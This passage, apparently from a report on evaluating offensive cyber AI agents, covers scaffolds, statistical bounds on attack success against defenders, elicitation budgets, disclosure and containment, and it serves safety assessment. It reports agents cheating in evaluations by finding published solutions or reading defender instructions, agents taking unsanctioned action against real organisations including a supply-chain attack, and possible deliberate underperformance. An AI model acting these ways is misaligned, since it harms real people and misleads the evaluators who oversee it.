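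These labels describe what went wrong, but in each case the scaffold, the model or both could be the cause. The table applies the labels to the running example.

| Failure | Possible scaffold cause | Possible model cause |
|---|---|---|
| Context drift | A summary dropped the refused login | The model overlooked the refusal in its context |
| Wrong route | The context omitted the second account | The model saw the second account and ignored it |
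| Dead-end plan | The scaffold kept inserting the old plan | The model made the same plan again from correct facts |
| Poor troubleshooting | Shortened output hid the cause of the error | The model misread a clear error |
| Mismatch with the real state | The record listed the old password as valid | The model assumed it had access that it never gained |

As with the memory faults described earlier, a reader can tell which column applies by checking the saved context. Irregular acknowledges that its measure of how well models track a system's state is still coarse. Its working draft describing the benchmark does not report how often each failure occurs.

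### Rating whole systems

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues for judging risk by the whole system (the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy) rather than by the model alone. The commercial interest noted earlier applies here too, because the firm launched its defensive product at the same time as the report.

Booz Allen's main evidence is the test in which Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Claude Mythos once it had a harness. Booz Allen does not give a score, the number of runs, a description of the harness or the version of Sonnet. The Next Web identifies the version as Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet in the ranking.

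The 67-point gap between the two models' overall scores may also overstate what the harness achieved. Half of each score measures research into software vulnerabilities, where Sonnet 5 scored 0 and Mythos scored 74. The other half measures progress through a network attack, where they scored 27 and 86. The report doesn't say whether the harness helped with both. It also gives no result for Mythos with the harness, so it's unclear whether the harness raises every model's score by a similar amount or helps only the weaker ones.

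Stronger models can also succeed without a harness. In the October update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), Claude Opus 5 took full control of the test network in every attempt with no added scaffolding. Together with the Sonnet result, this suggests that either a stronger model or a harness may be enough on that network. There is no sign that a defender changed the network, so these results provide little evidence about recovery.

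Rating whole systems makes sense for an organisation preparing for attackers whose tools it knows, and work by Hardy and colleagues suggests that such ratings are more reliable than ratings of models alone. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a harder question, because attackers may use scaffolds the developer never tested. Rating the model with one scaffold cannot show how much a better scaffold would add. Booz Allen's index still ranks its 30 models without added scaffolding, so it does not yet rate such pairings.

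## Setting lower and upper bounds on resilience

A developer can't test every scaffold an attacker might use, but it can try to bound the attack success rate. A lower bound is a rate the model has already reached against a particular defender. An upper bound is a rate that no attacker of a specified kind would exceed. Tests give lower bounds fairly directly, but upper bounds always depend on assumptions about what other people could do with the model.

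### What successes and failures establish

If an agent reaches its goal after a defender replaces a password, the model can recover from that response on that network with that scaffold. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound, but it warns that they may not carry over to other contexts. For example, an agent that copes with a replaced password may still fail when the defender isolates the server.

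The success also has to be genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The agent that looked up published solutions to the Dante lab and the one that read the defender's instructions would both have produced false lower bounds if nobody had checked.

A failure shows only that one model and scaffold failed within one budget. To infer an upper bound from failures, assessors must assume that their test agent is at least as dangerous as the attackers it represents. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls such an agent a "bounding adversary". Extra runs cannot prove this assumption, which depends on how the assessors' skill, time and tools compare with the attackers'.

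Retention, the defended success rate D divided by the undefended rate U, is harder to bound than success, because better elicitation can raise or lower it. But U cannot exceed 100%, so retention is never smaller than D. An agent that succeeds in 30% of defended runs has a retention of at least 30%, even if better elicitation would raise U. Assessors who need an upper bound should set it on D instead of retention, because D measures how often the attack succeeds against the defender.

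### Sampling error and the elicitation gap

If an agent fails in all n runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n runs fail, the upper limit on the agent's success rate is the rate at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. This limit is 45% after 5 failed runs, 22% after 12 and 5% after 59. It assumes that the runs are independent, and it applies only to the tested scaffold, network, defender and budget.

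The same calculation gives a lower limit when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which gives a lower limit of 78% for its success rate on that target without defenses, but no limit for its success rate with defenses.

More runs reduce sampling error but not the elicitation gap. In an invented example from the previous section, a model succeeded in 15% of defended runs with a basic scaffold and 60% with a better one. With a thousand runs on the basic scaffold, evaluators could estimate the 15% rate to within about two percentage points, but they would not learn that the model can reach 60%.

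Trying several scaffolds helps, but reporting the best result tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 20%, and an assessor runs each ten times. The highest of the three scores will average about 31%. The assessor should therefore choose the scaffold first, then measure it with fresh runs.

An example protocol from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a rule for sampling error. If a developer needs to show that a model is below a danger threshold but the 95% confidence interval includes that threshold, the developer must run more tests or treat the model as above the threshold. Developers who keep testing until the whole interval is below the threshold must correct for that stopping rule. METR adjusts for elicitation in a separate step.

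### What a small budget can add

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve an agent cheaply. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in an existing security scaffold on undefended puzzles. The attacker had no help from experts or stronger models, but could improve the agent in five ways:

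- run it repeatedly from the same starting point
- allow more rounds of interaction in each run
- have the model revise its own instructions after each failure
- retrain the model on its own successful runs
- have the model redesign its workflow and keep the versions that do better on practice puzzles

The budget was 8 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre processor, at a total cost of less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of 36 test puzzles from a contest for high-school students on a single attempt. The best method, revising the agent's instructions, raised this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a success rate above 81%.

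Part of that gain comes from more attempts, because the baseline allowed only one. But revising the instructions also worked better than simply repeating the attempt, so the agent benefited from learning about its earlier failures.

The other methods had drawbacks. Retraining on just 33 successful runs helped, but longer retraining made the model's attempts less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. In longer runs, the agent sometimes got stuck repeating one command. Longer runs could also fill the context window, especially if the scaffold had no way to shorten the history.

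Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that keep state. An attacker can try to open a copied file any number of times, but a login service may lock the account after a few failures. The researchers allow only one attempt on targets that keep state, which rules out repeating the attempt or revising the instructions between attempts.

A network with a responding defender also keeps state, so the 40% gain should not be applied to resilience. An attacker could still copy parts of the target and practise on them before the real attempt. The researchers include this kind of preparation, but a copy of the software would not show how the defender's staff would react.

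### Token limits and later checkpoints

AISI and Irregular's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) shows that a low token limit can make agents look less capable than they are, again on undefended targets. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run with the higher limit cost about $10, so the main expense was running many tasks several times.

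AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in human working time, that leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model in these tests completed The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens, so a limit below that would have made all of them look incapable of finishing it.

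If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the remaining growth by comparing success at the full budget with success at half of it:

g = (success at full budget − success at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the paper treats anything below one point as weak growth. All ten models tested on AISI's shorter security tasks were above one point at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because it reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview probably did so because it was already completing most of the steps.

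This test is hard to apply to a few long attacks. Growth of one point per tenfold increase in budget means the last doubling adds only 0.3 points, but one success in 20 runs is worth 5 points. Even if doubling the budget really added 5 points, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 20 runs showed it. A claim that success has levelled off therefore needs a margin of error.

The study also used a single scaffold, so a flat curve shows only that extra tokens have stopped helping with that scaffold. In a defended test, the curve could also flatten because the defender has blocked the last route of attack.

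A larger budget, like a better scaffold, can lower retention by raising only the undefended success rate. Assessors therefore need to plot the defended and undefended success rates over the same range of budgets.

Bounds can also go out of date when a developer updates a model without changing its name. After first testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Neither range had a defender. An upper bound based on the earlier checkpoint would have needed a margin for such improvements or a statement that it did not cover later versions.

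Short runs may reduce the cost of tracking these changes. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that statistical estimates from 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But it also finds that the new tasks each generation becomes able to complete are hard to predict. Short runs may therefore show that a model has improved without showing how far it could get against a defender.

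### Repeated attempts against a defender that remembers

Many evaluations report the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, each on a fresh copy of the target. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.2 and ten attempts, this is 89%.

A real defender may learn from the first failure. Suppose each failed attempt ends the whole campaign with probability d, perhaps because the defender finds the intruder and closes the way in. The attacker gets another attempt only after a failure that doesn't end the campaign, which has probability q = (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

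p + pq + pq² + … + pq^(k−1) = p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q)

The table uses p = 0.2.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 45% | 69% | 71% |
| 50% | 20% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When half of all failures end the campaign, ten attempts give a 33% chance of success, and further attempts add almost nothing. The last row corresponds to the case in which Wei and colleagues allow a single attempt.

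The formula assumes that p stays the same, but a defender who changes passwords after each intrusion could lower it. If p started at 20% and halved after every failure, ten attempts would give a 35% chance of success even if no failure ended the campaign. An agent that learns from its failures could raise p.

The right figure depends on whom the attacker is targeting. A criminal willing to attack any of ten similar organisations faces a new defender each time, so the 89% figure applies if the defenders don't warn each other. A spy who wants data from one organisation faces a defender that remembers earlier attempts. Assessors should report both figures, and they can estimate d by letting the agent try again on the same network without resetting the defender.

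### A procedure for assessors

Before they see any results, assessors should decide what kind of attacker they are modelling and fix its budget, time, skill and number of attempts, because there is always another way to improve an agent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there is no clear point at which elicitation is complete, and leaves open how much is appropriate.

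The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, describes an attacker that assessors could use in tests of attack agents. The attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The Code uses this description for threats to developers' own security, including theft of their models.

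Assessors then choose several scaffolds, including a strong general coding agent. At least two should handle memory differently, since scaffolds that all write the same kind of summary could share the same weakness. If money allows, assessors can run every combination of model, scaffold and defender, as described in the previous section.

Evaluators should tune these scaffolds on practice networks and keep the test networks separate. Guidelines from METR (2024) recommend this separation and warn that a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks may mean the agent is overfitted. For a resilience test, the practice networks also need defenders that respond to the agent.

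METR divides the failures that remain into three groups. Spurious failures, such as software bugs and refusals, have easy fixes, and assessors should correct them or count the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, so they stay in the score. Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that might cause problems on another, and METR lets assessors treat them as either spurious or real.

Memory faults can fall into more than one of these groups. METR lists a summary that omits important information as a tradeoff, but difficulty compressing a long task into the context window as a real failure. If a summary omits the refused login in the running example, one assessor could restore it and continue the run, while another could count the run as a failure, and both would be following the guidelines. METR acknowledges that it has not tested whether its groups are natural.

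The clearest solution is to report the scores with and without corrections. The uncorrected score is a demonstrated lower bound. The corrected score is an estimate of what a better scaffold might achieve, but it is not a lower bound because nobody has yet built a scaffold that avoids the fault without corrections.

Assessors should then plot success against tokens, money and hours. METR (2026) considers a raw score adequate when extra spending hardly changes it, but recommends a measure that accounts for spending when extra spending raises the score substantially. If the test includes a defender, assessors should plot hours separately, because a slower agent gives the defender more time. Wei and colleagues advise assessors to increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until success stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

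Finally, assessors should state any safety margin and explain its size. METR (2024) made an early attempt to estimate one by measuring how much further work improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are too old for the results to set a margin today, but assessors can repeat the exercise with current ones. They can measure how much the last round of tuning added, or ask a second team to beat the first team's score. If a second team quickly doubles the defended success rate, the first team's margin was probably too small.

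### What official guidance requires

The EU Code sets the most detailed official standard for elicitation. Developers that sign it commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods and to minimising the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation must match the abilities of the relevant attackers and the way people are expected to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

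Under the Code, evaluators should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that lower the score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Developers must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable.

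These rules would address many of the faults described in this report, but the requirements on elicitation don't mention defenders. The closest requirement is external validity, which means results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from the real world. A developer could follow that suggestion by disclosing that no defender responded, without running a test that included defenders.

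Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with EU law in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

METR's guidance is also voluntary, but it is more specific about what assessors should do. METR recommends that they read every test run that fell short of the best score, explain why it did, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. It suggests checking that declaration later by having another team try to find one. METR's sample framework for developers (2025) likewise includes state-of-the-art elicitation and suitable safety margins.

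Developers' own frameworks can be less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% for justifying that its elicitation was strong enough to match likely attackers. The developer had committed to intensive elicitation and acknowledged that others might put in significantly more effort than its own evaluators, but it had not shown that its tests were thorough enough. Under the assessment's criteria, developers should detail the methods that each kind of attacker would use.

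Because reporting standards were uneven, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers against the Code's elicitation requirements. One of its positive examples is a developer that reported using flexible token limits in its cyber evaluations.

### What a report should disclose

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is about a test configuration if it doesn't say how the testers elicited those capabilities. For resilience, that configuration includes the agent's memory and the defender as well as the prompts and tools. The table lists the minimum configuration details to report.

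| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint, reasoning settings and active safeguards, and how many runs ended in a refusal |
| Scaffold | Its version, tools and built-in attack knowledge, and the other scaffolds tried |
| Memory | What the state record holds, who writes it, how it handles stale entries, what reaches the model, and whether anything carries over between runs |
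| Summaries | When they start, which model and prompt produce them, how much recent history stays intact, and whether the testers saved the text before and after |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, turns, time, money and attempts, and how many runs hit each limit |
| Defender | Its permitted actions, skill or model, head start, duty to keep services running, and memory of earlier attempts |
| Comparison runs | Results with no defender and with an inactive one |
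| Excluded runs | The rule, who applied it, the number removed from each condition, and the results with those runs included |
| Results | Defended and undefended success with confidence limits, plotted against effort |
| Margin | Its size, the reasons for it, and the attackers and model versions it covers |

Some details, such as full prompts or working attack tools, could help attackers. Assessors can describe these publicly in general terms and let an independent reviewer inspect the originals.

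METR's rule is that excluding or repeating runs because of spurious failures should not lower the total score, and METR treats a significantly lower score as evidence of gaming. A defended test needs a second check, because removing failures only from the undefended runs would lower retention and make the agent look more brittle.

The list also includes evidence from individual runs, because pass rates can hide important faults. AISI notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks, and that bugs can make an agent look weaker than it is, so it increasingly analyses transcripts alongside scores.

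### The cost of overstating risk

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. This protects against errors from weak elicitation, but combining several cautious steps can make the final estimate useless.

Suppose an agent fails in all 12 defended runs. An assessor takes the 22% upper limit, doubles it in case attackers have better scaffolds, and doubles it again to allow for later checkpoints. The upper bound is then 88%, although the agent has never succeeded. With 59 failed runs, the same doublings would give about 20%. More testing can therefore make a cautious bound informative, but only if the assessor has good reasons for both doublings.

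Overstating resilience could lead to access restrictions that keep a model from defenders, some of whom, according to AISI, have made significant advances in finding software weaknesses with recent models. Exaggerated warnings could also lead organisations to spend money on the wrong protections or ignore later warnings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker would, but judges this probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort.

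How much caution makes sense depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let a be the cost of restricting a model that is safe, b the cost of releasing one that is dangerous, and π the probability that it is dangerous. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

π > a / (a + b)

If a dangerous release would be nine times as harmful as a needless restriction, the threshold is 10%. The relative weight of these two errors is a policy choice, so assessors should not hide it inside a technical safety margin. They should report the measured rate, the sampling limit and the allowance for better elicitation separately, so that decision-makers can see how much of the final bound comes from evidence and how much from judgement.

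### Tools that secure testing removes

Safe testing can weaken elicitation. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that tries to reach victims through software they rely on). On 1 October it described how it had made its test environment more secure and what work remained.

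Testers can contain an agent by cutting off its internet access, but this also removes public documentation, software downloads and online services that a real attacker could use. If the agent still succeeds, the result is a valid lower bound on its resilience, and attackers with more tools might do better. If it fails, the result is weaker evidence for an upper bound, because the agent may have needed something the testers withheld.

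Apart from the safety risks, an agent with open web access may find a published solution. Assessors can avoid some of the tradeoff by supplying local copies of ordinary documentation and software, without solutions to the test.

Containment can also interfere with a measurement of resilience. If the test environment blocks a connection, the agent may conclude that the defender has closed a route and abandon a plan that would have worked. METR counts test restrictions that are accidentally too tight as infrastructure bugs, which assessors should fix. Intentional restrictions need to stay, but assessors can log every blocked request and check whether the agent changed its plan afterwards. They can also run the undefended test under the same restrictions to make the comparison with the defended test fair.
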